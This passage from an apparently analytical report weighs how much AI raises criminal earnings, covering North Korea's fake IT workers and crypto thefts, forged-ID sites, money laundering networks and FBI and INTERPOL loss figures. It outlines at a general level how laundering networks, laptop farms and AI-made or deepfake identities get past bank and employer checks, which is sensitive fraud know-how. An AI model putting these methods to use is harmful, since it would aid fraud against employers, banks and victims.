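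A lone fraudster can attempt this with public pictures and a cheap voice-cloning service. He doesn't need a criminal reputation, because a frightened parent isn't likely to ask whether he kept his promises to earlier victims. He doesn't need staff to keep up a long conversation either, because the family may have only minutes to decide. Organised groups can make more calls and receive larger payments, but their advantage over a person working alone is smaller here than when they extort companies.

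## North Korea's fake workers and cryptocurrency thefts

North Korea is the clearest case of a government that commits fraud and theft for money. Thousands of its citizens hold remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false names, while its hackers steal cryptocurrency. International sanctions limit what the country can earn legally, and American officials say both schemes help pay for its weapons programmes. North Korea was running both before capable chatbots existed, which gives us a rough baseline for judging what AI has added.

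### How the fake workers get hired and paid

The workers need helpers in the country where they claim to live. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* draws on court documents to describe a network that operated from about 2021 to October 2024:

1. The network used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies.
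2. Employers supplied work laptops, and helpers kept hundreds of these computers in their own homes, known as laptop farms.
3. Workers overseas connected to the laptops remotely, so they appeared to be in the United States.
4. The companies paid money into the accounts of shell firms that the helpers had set up, and the helpers sent much of it abroad.

The scheme made more than $5 million for the North Korean government, an average of roughly $50,000 per employer. That is well below a year's pay for most American software developers, so many of the jobs probably didn't last long. The scheme also cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, computer repairs and other damage. Six helpers in the United States received nearly $700,000 between them, about $1 for every $7 the government made.

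The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* and Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, describe two similar cases:

| Defendants | Role | US employers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Ran the network above and hosted laptops | More than 100 | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sold stolen identities to the workers | 40 | 60 months in prison |
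| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo | Allegedly hosted laptops and helped with false documents | About 70 | Arrested; charges announced in October 2026 |

Prosecutors allege that the last scheme earned more than $3 million between 2019 and 2026. When the Justice Department (2026) announced the charges, it also said authorities had searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices, fewer than five per location. Searches in the Wang case two years earlier had found more than 70 devices at eight locations, or about nine each. That fits an FBI finding that the North Koreans now use more laptop farms with fewer machines at each, so that a single raid does less damage.

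Most of those imprisoned over these schemes are helpers. Eight other defendants in the Wang case remain at large. The workers face little of the risk of punishment that Becker's model describes.

Official estimates of the scheme's total size are hard to reconcile. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) refers to thousands of workers. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by 11 countries that track sanctions breaches, found workers in at least eight countries. It placed the overwhelming majority in China but put the number there at only 1,000 to 1,500. Hyde (2026), in *FBI*, cites a US Treasury estimate that the workers generated nearly $800 million in 2024.

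American officials said in 2022 that a single worker could earn up to $300,000 a year. Even if every worker earned that much, it would take about 2,700 of them to bring in $800 million. Workers inside North Korea may make up the difference, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Some workers may also now earn more than $300,000 because they hold several jobs at once.

The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85 to 90% of the workers' revenue, so most of whatever AI adds to their earnings goes to the state.

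### What the workers used AI for

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its model Claude at every stage of the scheme. They used it to invent career histories, write job applications and prepare for interviews, and some used it during coding tests. But about 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job, such as writing code, fixing errors and answering colleagues.

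Some workers seemed unable to do the job without AI. Anthropic simulated examples of the kind of request it saw, such as asking how to use an email program or what a smiling emoticon meant. Yet workers like these apparently passed technical interviews and satisfied their employers.

North Korea used to train such workers for years at its leading universities, which probably limited how many it could send. Anthropic concludes that AI has effectively removed this limit and that each worker can now probably hold several jobs. AI could also increase earnings without more stolen identities. If it helps a worker keep a job for a year instead of six months, the worker earns twice as much using the same name and laptop.

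Anthropic's evidence that untrained workers can hold jobs with AI is stronger than its evidence of how common such workers are, because those who needed the most help had the most reason to use Claude. Anthropic also did not compare their earnings with those of workers who had no AI.

AI can also help with impersonation. Hyde reports that workers have used it to write CVs and to swap faces during live video interviews. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) reports that the networks the US Treasury sanctioned in October used AI tools, cryptocurrency and money laundering, but does not estimate how much of the money depended on AI.

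North Korean workers also hire people to get around limits on their skill and language, according to the FBI's latest warning. They increasingly get jobs at Western companies and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, a fraction of the salary to do the work. They pay freelancers to apply for jobs and attend interviews as well. Americans appear on camera, verify false identities and even take drug tests for them.

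This makes the uplift from AI smaller than Anthropic's account suggests. Suppose a job pays $100,000 and a freelancer would do the work for $20,000. A worker who can't code keeps $80,000 by hiring the freelancer, or about $100,000 by using an AI model that costs almost nothing. AI then raises the worker's proceeds by about a quarter, although someone who saw only the worker's chats might credit it with the whole salary.

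Oddly, the North Koreans are hiring more people while AI gets better at programming. According to the FBI, these helpers let them avoid detection and hold more jobs at once. Coding may no longer be the hardest part of the scheme. An AI model can't receive a laptop at an American address or give fingerprints, and a worker with four jobs may have two meetings at the same time.

### From Bybit to Binance

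North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts bring in much more per crime. The hacking group that American agencies call TraderTraitor has targeted cryptocurrency companies since at least 2020, according to *TraderTraitor*, a joint warning by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Treasury. The Record cites estimates by the analysis company Chainalysis that North Korean groups stole $660.5 million in 2023 and $1.34 billion in 2024. The monitoring team's total for 2024 is lower, at $1.19 billion, because the team counts only thefts it can attribute to North Korea with high certainty.

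In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025). It made up most of the year's total, which the US State Department put at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

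On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) summarises the company's first account of what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Event | AI mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| June | An employee on the team that builds Binance's wallets downloads a tool that the hackers have tampered with | None |
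| September | A second engineer interviews for a fictitious job, meets the supposed chief executive online and downloads malicious code | None |
| 20 October | The hackers use a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers | Binance's own tool |
| 29 October | They use one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft | None |

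Binance discovered the first breach, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. They came back three months later through a different employee. They moved the first 233 million units of one cryptocurrency in four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets were later frozen, which left roughly $3.45 billion unfrozen.

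Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, argues that only the AI tool was new, and that it belonged to the victim. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Hackers had used false recruiters, infected downloads and stolen credentials for years. The Record describes TraderTraitor using fake recruiter accounts in 2023.

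He argues convincingly that the hackers didn't need AI of their own, but they may still have used it. A model could have written the recruiter's messages or some of the malicious code without leaving any sign. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Binance's chief executive as saying that the attackers destroyed tools and traces as they went. Binance hasn't explained publicly how much the internal tool helped. The tool may have saved the hackers only a few days if they could have reached the two developers' computers another way.

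A company's own AI tool is useful to any intruder who can reach it, including one working alone. The intruder doesn't have to pay for it or open an account that a developer might ban. But getting that far inside Binance took a fake company, two successful deceptions and more than four months. That is easier for a team on a government payroll than for someone who depends on theft for income.

### What AI adds to trained staff, patience and protection

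The remote workers are the strongest case for a large gain from AI. It lets the government use people who lack the training or English these jobs used to require, and it lets capable workers do more. If a shortage of qualified people was the main limit on the scheme, North Korea could expand it quickly.

North Korea's fake-worker scheme was already large before ChatGPT came out. In May 2022, six months earlier, American officials reported that the workers earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Officials still use the same phrase, which could mean $200 million or $900 million, so we can't tell from it whether revenue grew after the workers got AI. Each additional job also requires an identity, an address and someone to look after the laptop, and the police keep arresting those helpers.

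The hackers probably have less to gain, in relative terms, than the remote workers. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) cautions against treating the two groups as one, because the remote workers may also commit cybercrime for money but don't necessarily have the same intent or technical ability as the government's hacking units. An assistant that turns a non-programmer into a passable web developer adds less to a team that was already breaking into cryptocurrency exchanges in 2020.

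The growth in thefts is weak evidence that AI made the hackers better. Chainalysis estimates that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, but one theft as large as Binance's can raise a year's average by itself. Cryptocurrency prices and the amount of money exchanges hold also affect how much is stolen.

Comparing the Binance theft with another North Korean operation suggests that access to the right target matters more than AI. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns US IT Workers* (2026) describes hackers who used AI face swaps in fake job interviews. They infected at least 30,000 devices and sent $10.71 million in cryptocurrency to North Korea, at most $357 per device on average. The Binance theft required control of only a few engineers' computers.

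Losing access to one AI company's models doesn't necessarily stop such campaigns either. In October 2024 Anthropic immediately banned two of four accounts that another North Korean fake-interview campaign had created, and the hackers abandoned the other two without using them. Outside researchers later linked the campaign to more than 140 victims. The hackers may have used a different model or not needed one.

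Even so, a small improvement in the thefts could be worth as much as a large one in the job scheme. If AI raised the workers' revenue by 25% from the Treasury's 2024 estimate, North Korea would gain about $200 million a year. It would gain roughly the same amount on average if AI made a $3.45 billion theft six percentage points more likely to succeed. Both percentages are hypothetical, and the theft figure ignores the share kept by the Chinese laundering networks that take over much of the stolen cryptocurrency.

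The evidence suggests that AI is useful to the remote workers but matters less than organisation in the thefts. Comparing how many jobs each worker holds, and for how long, before and after getting access to AI would give better evidence about the workers. If AI has removed the skill limit, we would also expect the government to send people abroad with much less training, and those people to pay fewer freelancers to do their work.

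### Governments that shelter or hire criminals

No other country is known to run employment fraud on this scale. According to the FBI, only North Korea devotes national resources to placing teams of workers in Western companies. Other governments benefit from crime or enable it in different ways.

China and Russia host many of the workers. A UN resolution gave every country until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning income there, but the monitoring team found more than 1,000 computing workers in China in 2024 and 2025. It also found that North Korea planned to send 40,000 labourers to Russia, including several groups of computing workers. This is good evidence that the host governments tolerate the workers' presence, but it doesn't show that those governments direct the fraud. The team's members are also not neutral. They include the United States, South Korea and Japan, and they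 set up the team after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that previously did this monitoring.

The strongest evidence that states hire criminals comes from court convictions. Didenko sold stolen identities to North Korean workers. In 2018 an American court sentenced Karim Baratov, a Canadian hacker for hire, to five years in prison after he admitted breaking into email accounts for an officer of Russia's security service. Neither arrangement depended on AI, since both men started before capable chatbots existed.

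If criminals like these use AI, the price of their services determines who gains. A hacker who charges a fixed fee for each account keeps the money he saves by working faster. The government gains if competition forces him to charge less, or if he can now break into accounts that he couldn't before.

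## Forged documents, identity checks and money laundering

North Korea's workers use false identities to get jobs, and many other criminals use them to open accounts for stolen money. AI has made forged pictures easier to get, but there is much less evidence that it has made stolen money easier to move.

### Three ways to check an identity

Banks, exchanges and employers can ask for a picture of a document, watch the applicant on live video, or inspect the document itself.

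| Check | What the forger needs | How much AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded picture of a document | A convincing image | A great deal |
| Live video | A face that matches the document and reacts naturally | Partly |
| Physical inspection | Materials, printing equipment and working security features | Hardly at all |

Someone who checks an identity document from a picture can't feel the plastic or tilt the hologram. General AI models can now fake these pictures, and the scam network in Poipet used ChatGPT to do so. A live check is harder to pass, although the Hong Kong loan case suggests that face-swapping software sometimes succeeds.

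Forgers of physical documents still need equipment or a manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California man pleads guilty to making fake id's for delivery drivers* describes a traveller whose car contained a card printer and blank plastic when border officers inspected it in July 2025. Two sellers in Virginia imported high-quality counterfeit licences from China, according to the department's *Two Virginia men plead guilty to trafficking in fake IDs*. AI could help design such cards, but somebody would still have to print and deliver them.

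### OnlyFake and VerifTools

In February 2026 Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, his website, OnlyFake, sold pictures of false documents from about 2021 to 2024, including driving licences for every US state and passports for the United States and about 56 other countries. Customers generated at least 10,000 images, which the site sold in packs of up to 1,000. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds.

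OnlyFake became famous as an AI forger. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* reported in early 2024 that the site charged $15 for an image and claimed to make it with neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. The reporters used one of the fake IDs to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange, but one success doesn't show how often such images worked.

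AI may have had little to do with OnlyFake. 404 Media saw no evidence that the site used generative AI, according to Resistant AI's *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud*. *Chasing OnlyFake* (Indra, 2025) traces the business to an ordinary seller of document templates whose 2021 website looked almost the same. AI seems to have supplied only the portraits and signatures, and Indra thinks the site used the term mainly for marketing. Indra's employer, Resistant AI, sells tools for detecting forged documents, so it has little reason to play down AI forgery. The Department of Justice's announcement doesn't mention AI.

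OnlyFake probably sold many more than 10,000 images. At the $15 price 404 Media reported, $1.2 million would equal 80,000 sales, though Nazarenko may also have earned money in other ways, for example from templates. Production wasn't the limit. The site claimed that it could generate up to 20,000 documents a day, so even 80,000 would have taken only four days.

VerifTools, a larger marketplace, sold false documents for as little as $9. American authorities seized its web addresses in August 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* reports that the FBI had linked about $6.4 million in illicit proceeds to the marketplace. At $9 or more each, that would be at most about 710,000 documents. The FBI opened its investigation in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and the announcement attributes none of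 the forgeries to AI.

Dutch police seized two physical and 21 virtual servers in the same operation, according to SecurityWeek's *VerifTools Fake ID Operation Dismantled by Law Enforcement*. Biometric Update's *Dutch police, FBI take down fake identity document site VerifTools* reports that the service soon reappeared at another address. OnlyFake had also returned after its 2024 publicity, offering 1,000 images for $1,500, according to Biometric Update's *Au10tix researchers discover relaunched fake ID generation site OnlyFake*.

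These prices are a better baseline for uplift than the skill of a traditional forger. A novice who makes a fake ID with AI could already have bought a picture of one for $9 to $15, so AI saves him that money and the trouble of finding a seller he can trust. His gain would seem enormous if the baseline were forging an ID by hand, which 404 Media describes as a profession that can take years to master.

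The bulk price of $1.50 per image suits organised groups better, because a lone fraudster has little use for a thousand false passports. Even a group may gain only modestly from cheaper images. Mai and colleagues cite a figure of 30% for the share of false bank account applications that involve forged documents, so most must rely on something else.

Criminals can instead use real people's stolen details. A defendant in a laundering scheme that moved at least $67 million had personal information stolen from thousands of US residents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Vietnamese National Pleads Guilty To Conspiring To Commit Identity Theft*.

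It is unclear whether one person or a group ran OnlyFake. Nazarenko used the name John Wick, which the site's publicity presented as a separate person from its administrator. Indra concluded that an organised group managed the business. Either way, the $1.2 million was small compared with what customers could have moved through the accounts they opened. If customers had used 1,000 of the images to open one account each, and moved $9,000 through each account, the total would have been $9 million.

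### Invented people and borrowed faces

A synthetic identity is a fictitious person assembled from real and invented details. An AI-made portrait is useful because it can give the fictitious person a face that belongs to no real person.

FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned banks about deepfakes in November. Its analysis of banks' reports found that criminals had opened accounts with false identities, probably made with generative AI, and used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. The other frauds included cheque, credit card and loan fraud, according to Global Relay's *FinCEN alert on fraud schemes involving deepfake media*. This is good evidence that the method has worked, but FinCEN gave no figure for how often.

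The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) repeats this finding but cites the 2024 alert as its source, so it isn't independent evidence and doesn't show that the problem has grown.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, collected further cases in *Horizon Scan*, its 2025 study of AI. In one jurisdiction, criminals combined details from stolen identity documents with their own details. They used these hybrid identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition.

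The same jurisdiction reported a $25 million theft through a deepfake video conference. FATF doesn't name the company, but the case closely resembles the Arup theft. Authorities froze part of the money, according to FATF, though the Hong Kong government's 2024 account did not mention this. The authorities also described deepfakes and synthetic identities getting past customer checks, but FATF doesn't make clear whether this happened in the $25 million case. If it did, AI helped the thieves receive the money as well as deceive the employee.

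In another country, fraudsters broadcast a fake news report in which well-known presenters promoted shares in a fraudulent company. They moved the proceeds into cryptocurrency and used deepfakes to pass the identity checks for their digital wallets. Of the cases in FATF's study, this is the clearest example of AI helping criminals both deceive victims and launder the proceeds. The fraudsters bought their software from a foreign supplier. FATF doesn't say how many people took part or how much they made.

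Banks can sometimes catch false identities because forgers reuse material. One bank asked a company with suspicious transactions for photographs of its premises, and the bank's software found that the background in the photographs strongly resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. A group that opens hundreds of accounts is more likely to reuse material than a lone fraudster who opens one, which limits the advantage of forging in bulk.

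### How criminals launder money

Textbooks divide money laundering into three stages:

1. **Placement** gets criminal money into the financial system.
2. **Layering** moves it between accounts, companies or currencies to obscure where it came from.
3. **Integration** returns it to the criminal as apparently legitimate income or property.

A drug dealer has to get cash into the banking system, while a scammer's victim often sends money that is already there. That money might then move from the receiving account through a cryptocurrency wallet and a shell company (a business that exists mainly on paper), and end up as a payment for consulting work that nobody did.

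Laundering matters more as fraud grows. New Kerala's *FATF Warns of Soaring Cyber Fraud Fueling Global Money Laundering Risks* reports that 90% of the jurisdictions in a FATF assessment see fraud as a major money laundering risk.

Money launderers often use accounts belonging to mules, people who move money for them. The U.S. Treasury sorts mules by how much they know. Unwitting mules may think they are helping a romantic partner or doing a real job, and they usually use their own accounts. Witting mules ignore warnings because they want the money. Complicit mules know what they are doing, and often use false identities and accounts in the names of shell companies. Better forged documents therefore help complicit mules most, since the others rarely need them.

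A complicit helper in Maryland usually charged fraudsters 20% or more of the money he received and passed on. That is at least twice the commission in Florêncio and Herley's example, which fits the argument that accounts are still scarce. This is only one case, though, and his fee may reflect the risk he took rather than a general shortage of accounts.

### Chinese-language laundering networks

Large criminal groups can hire professional launderers instead of recruiting mules themselves. Over the past decade, Chinese networks have become the leading professional launderers for drug traffickers and other international crime groups, according to the U.S. Treasury. Their business depends on two sets of customers:

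1. A criminal group has dollars in the United States that it can't easily explain.
2. A Chinese citizen wants dollars there but faces China's limits on sending money abroad.
3. The broker collects the criminals' dollars and gives them to the Chinese buyer.
4. The buyer pays the broker in renminbi, China's currency, through an account in China.

Neither the criminals selling dollars nor the Chinese customers buying them have to send money across the border. The buyers pay high fees, so the brokers can charge criminals less than rival launderers do. This makes laundering fees harder to use as a test of AI's effects, because a fall in fees may be due to Chinese demand for dollars rather than better technology.

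Between 2020 and 2024, American financial institutions filed more than 137,000 reports on suspected Chinese laundering networks, covering $312 billion in transactions, or about $62 billion a year. Banks report transactions on suspicion, without proof of laundering, so some of these may be innocent.

The networks also launder money from fraud. In February 2025, American authorities arrested three people accused of setting up shell companies that received more than $13 million from victims of cryptocurrency investment scams. Other groups had workers buy electronics with stolen gift cards, store them in warehouses and ship them to Asia, none of which a language model can do.

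The analysis company Chainalysis estimates that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, or about $44 million a day. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* puts all laundering on blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers, at $82 billion that year, up from $10 billion in 2020. The Chinese-language networks used nearly 1,800 active wallets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Each wallet therefore handled an average of about $9 million, far more than a typical money mule could.

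This growth is poor evidence that AI has helped money launderers. Security Boulevard's *Fast-Growing Chinese Crime Networks Launder 20% of Illicit Crypto* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency networks emerged during the Covid-19 pandemic, which was before capable chatbots existed. Criminals also had more cryptocurrency to launder by 2025.

Launderers and their customers have reason not to trust each other, so many of the networks use "guarantee" platforms, marketplaces that hold payments in escrow. Vendors also advertise their reliability. Asia Times reproduces an advert showing piles of cash, probably meant to show that the vendor can pay customers. AI can easily fake such a picture but is no substitute for money held in escrow.

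Escrow may help lone fraudsters more than AI does, because it lets them hire a launderer without knowing anyone in the business. But some laundering services use large networks of money mules to reach mainstream exchanges, so the lone fraudster still depends on many people, even though someone else recruits them.

### What official reports have documented

Official reports describe many ways in which launderers might use AI, but far fewer cases in which they did.

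| Stage | Documented AI use | Warnings and scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Accounts opened with suspected AI-made identities (FinCEN), and hybrid identities used to get past bank checks (FATF) | Agents that recruit and manage mules (FATF) |
| Layering | Deepfakes used to register wallets for fraud proceeds (FATF) | False invoices and agents that schedule many small transfers (FATF) |
| Integration | No specific case | Fake trading companies with invented records, suppliers and websites (FATF) |

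Most of the documented cases involve gaining access to accounts and wallets. None shows an AI agent choosing how to move the money or running a laundering operation on its own. FATF calls fully automated laundering a potential risk.

FATF writes that several of its scenarios come from real cases, but it doesn't identify them. In one scenario, AI agents move money through hundreds of mules' accounts and launder millions of dollars a month through online gambling. If the agents moved $3 million a month through 300 accounts, each account would handle $10,000 a month. AI would save a great deal of administration, but the operation would still need 300 account holders.

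The U.S. Treasury discusses AI in its chapter on fraud, but its sections on money mules and Chinese laundering networks don't mention it. The Treasury does link AI and other technologies to a rise in the median loss in sentenced money laundering cases, from $208,000 in 2019 to $526,000 in 2024. This is weak evidence, because many of the crimes sentenced in 2024 probably took place before criminals had capable AI models.

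Europol doesn't mention AI in its 2026 account of laundering through cryptocurrency either, although it describes a lot of automation. One service, Cryptomixer, pooled different customers' Bitcoin to make it harder for investigators to trace. Police shut it down in November 2025, by which time it had handled more than €1.3 billion since 2016. Ordinary software was therefore doing much of the layering years before ChatGPT, so AI has less to add.

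Launderers may be using AI even though these reports don't mention it. A bank sees the same transfer whether a person or a model planned it. Launderers could also use AI to write adverts, translate messages or invent an explanation for a payment without leaving any trace in the transaction. Launderers on the Dread forum hardly mentioned AI either, but neither the forum data nor the official reports can show what they do in private.

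### Could false accounts replace money mules?

If AI can invent a customer who passes an identity check, criminals may no longer need a real person to hold an account. This is the most serious objection to the idea that moving money will remain the main limit on fraud. Europol notes that fraudsters already exploit app-based banks that open accounts quickly, and FinCEN's evidence shows that some false customers pass these checks.

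Suppose a gang wants to move $1 million. If each money mule handles $9,000 and keeps 10%, the gang needs about 111 mules and pays them $100,000 in total. The gang could instead open accounts in false names. If each account handles $2,000 before the bank closes it, the gang needs 500 accounts. The next table uses OnlyFake's bulk price of $1.50 per image, but the other figures are invented.

| Successful applications | Other cost per application | Applications needed | Total cost |
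|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $20 | 5,000 | $107,500 |
| 1 in 10 | $5, with AI doing more of the work | 5,000 | $32,500 |
| 1 in 100 | $5, with AI doing more of the work | 50,000 | $325,000 |

The pictures cost only $7,500 in the first two cases, so making them cheaper would hardly matter. Whether false accounts cost less than mules depends on how many applications succeed and how much work each one takes. False accounts could become cheaper if an AI agent can fill in forms and answer routine questions at low cost, but mules remain much cheaper if banks reject 99% of the applications.

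Each false customer may need a working phone number, and Europol describes a Latvian network of seven people that supplied these in bulk. It ran 40,000 SIM cards in at least 1,200 devices, and its clients used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Criminals can therefore produce false customers on an industrial scale, but doing so takes equipment, suppliers and people to run it. Most lone fraudsters would have to rent such a service.

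After opening a false account, a criminal also has to keep the bank from shutting it down. FATF lists rapid transfers to new accounts and immediate withdrawals among the signs of fraud that investigators look for. An invented customer lacks two advantages of a money mule, who can answer the bank's questions in person and whose own account usually has a history of ordinary payments.

So far, false identities seem to let each money mule run more accounts rather than remove the need for mules. The U.S. Treasury reports that some mules in Chinese networks operate dozens of accounts at several banks under different fake identities. If one person runs 30 accounts, the network needs 29 fewer account holders, but it still needs someone to collect cash, visit banks and deal with problems. The Treasury doesn't attribute these identities to AI, though AI could make them easier to produce.

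Hong Kong's figures show that real account holders were still common in 2025. But arrests can't show whether money mules are disappearing, because police may find nobody to arrest when an account is in an invented name. Banks could provide better evidence by publishing how many of the accounts they close for laundering belong to real people and how many to invented ones, and how much money passes through each kind.

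If false accounts did become reliable, lone fraudsters could gain the most in relative terms. Someone who takes $100,000 a year and pays a launderer 20% keeps $80,000. Without the launderer, he could keep up to $20,000 more, a 25% rise in income. A group that takes $50 million and pays 5% could gain up to $2.5 million, but its income would rise by only about 5%. However, the lone fraudster would need 50 accounts if each handled $2,000, and he would have to keep them working while he ran his scams.

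State-linked thieves have much less use for small false accounts. They would need more than 380,000 accounts, moving $9,000 through each, to get the unfrozen $3.45 billion from the Binance theft into the banking system. The Chinese-language networks could process the same sum in about 78 days at their average daily volume in 2025.

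## What complaint and loss statistics show

Complaint statistics cover many more victims than court cases and company reports, which describe criminals whom somebody caught or chose to write about. They include people who lost small sums to fraudsters who are never identified. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public, and its 2025 figures are the first to include a count of complaints that mention AI.

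### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | About $20,700 |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | About $39,900 |
| AI share | 2.2% | 4.3% | |

Victims who mentioned AI in their complaints lost almost twice as much on average as victims overall, but most of the difference comes from the types of crime involved. Investment fraud costs victims far more than most other crimes, and it made up 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. If victims who mentioned AI had lost the usual average for their type of crime ($118,500 for investment fraud and $13,100 for everything else), their overall average would still have been about $33,600, so the mix of crimes explains about two-thirds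 of the gap.

This calculation is rough because the FBI's breakdown by type leaves out about 8,900 of the AI complaints, which are counted here as other crimes. Those complaints had an average loss of only about $10,700, so few of them can have been typical investment frauds.

| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Share of all complaints of that type | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
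|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise, including CEO fraud | 135 | 0.5% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $1,670 | $1,370 |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 | $8,950 |

Victims who mentioned AI lost more than average to investment fraud and CEO fraud, but less to romance and technical support scams. Perhaps some romance victims noticed the AI and stopped paying. The high average for CEO fraud depends on very few cases. One loss as large as Arup's would account for about 85% of the $30.3 million total.

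The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it refers to AI. Many victims can't tell that a model wrote the messages they received, so they don't mention it. Others may blame AI for an ordinary forgery. Someone who invested in a fictitious "AI trading system" could also be counted, even if the fraudster used no AI.

Estimates of how often ransomware attackers use AI depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints mention AI, but 84% of the ransomware victims in Semperis's poll of IT and security professionals said their attackers had used it.

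Age may also affect who mentions AI. People aged 60 or over mention it in 1.6% of their complaints and people aged 17 or under in 2.7%, though the two groups also suffer different crimes.

Investment complaints that mention AI report $632 million in losses, out of more than $8 billion for all investment fraud. The FBI concludes from this gap that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most investment fraudsters don't use AI.

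Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not show how much AI added, because criminals would have stolen some of the money without it. If AI multiplies takings by *u*, it adds 1 − 1/*u* of the total. If *u* is 1.2, AI added a sixth of the FBI's $893 million, or about $149 million. If criminals used AI in frauds responsible for 40% of all reported losses, the same uplift would have added about $1.4 billion. AI's real contribution could be far below the FBI's figure or above it.

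### Losses over time and in other countries

The FBI has only one year of figures on crime involving AI, which isn't enough to show a trend. Its figures for total losses go back much further, but losses were already rising quickly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. In dollars, the 2024 and 2025 increases were the largest. Nobody knows how much losses would have grown without AI.

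INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) cites police figures showing that fraud losses in Singapore fell to about $721 million in 2025. In their 2024–25 assessment, British police reported a 33% rise in losses. Criminals could use much the same AI models against victims in both countries, so other factors, such as bank controls and policing, must also have a large effect. INTERPOL gives no separate figure for losses involving AI in either country.

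### Where INTERPOL's 4.5 figure comes from

INTERPOL (2026) announced in March that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. If that were right, it would be the most direct evidence available of what criminals gain from AI. In its full assessment, INTERPOL more cautiously calls the figure an estimate and cites the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis.

In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), submitted to a US Senate committee, Chainalysis compared cryptocurrency scams with and without visible blockchain payments to Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models. Scams with such payments took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 taken by scams without them.

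Those figures are revenue, not profit. If the first group spent $2 million per scam on staff, adverts and laundering, and the second spent $200,000, their profits would be $1.2 million and $519,000, a ratio of only 2.3. Chainalysis also studied only cryptocurrency scams, while INTERPOL applied the result to fraud in general.

Chainalysis compares scammers who bought AI in one particular way with all other scammers, many of whom probably use AI too. Asia Times, which republished the analysis, notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, where Chainalysis can't see the purchases. Others may use free chatbots.

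The most serious problem is that large groups have more money to spend on tools and more use for them. The next table shows 1,000 invented scam operations whose income is unaffected by AI tools. Large operations take in $5 million each and small ones $500,000.

| | Large operations | Small operations | Average takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an AI seller | 60 | 40 | $3.2 million |
| Do not pay an AI seller | 40 | 860 | $700,000 |

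The buyers take about 4.6 times as much as the others, almost exactly the ratio Chainalysis found, even though AI added nothing. AI may still help real scammers, but we can't use the ratio to measure how much.

Burns Koven reports, from Chainalysis data, that scams using phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Some of the kits probably cost less than $500, so if buying one multiplied a scammer's income by 688, almost every scammer would have one. A more likely explanation is that the biggest operations buy the most kits and accounts.

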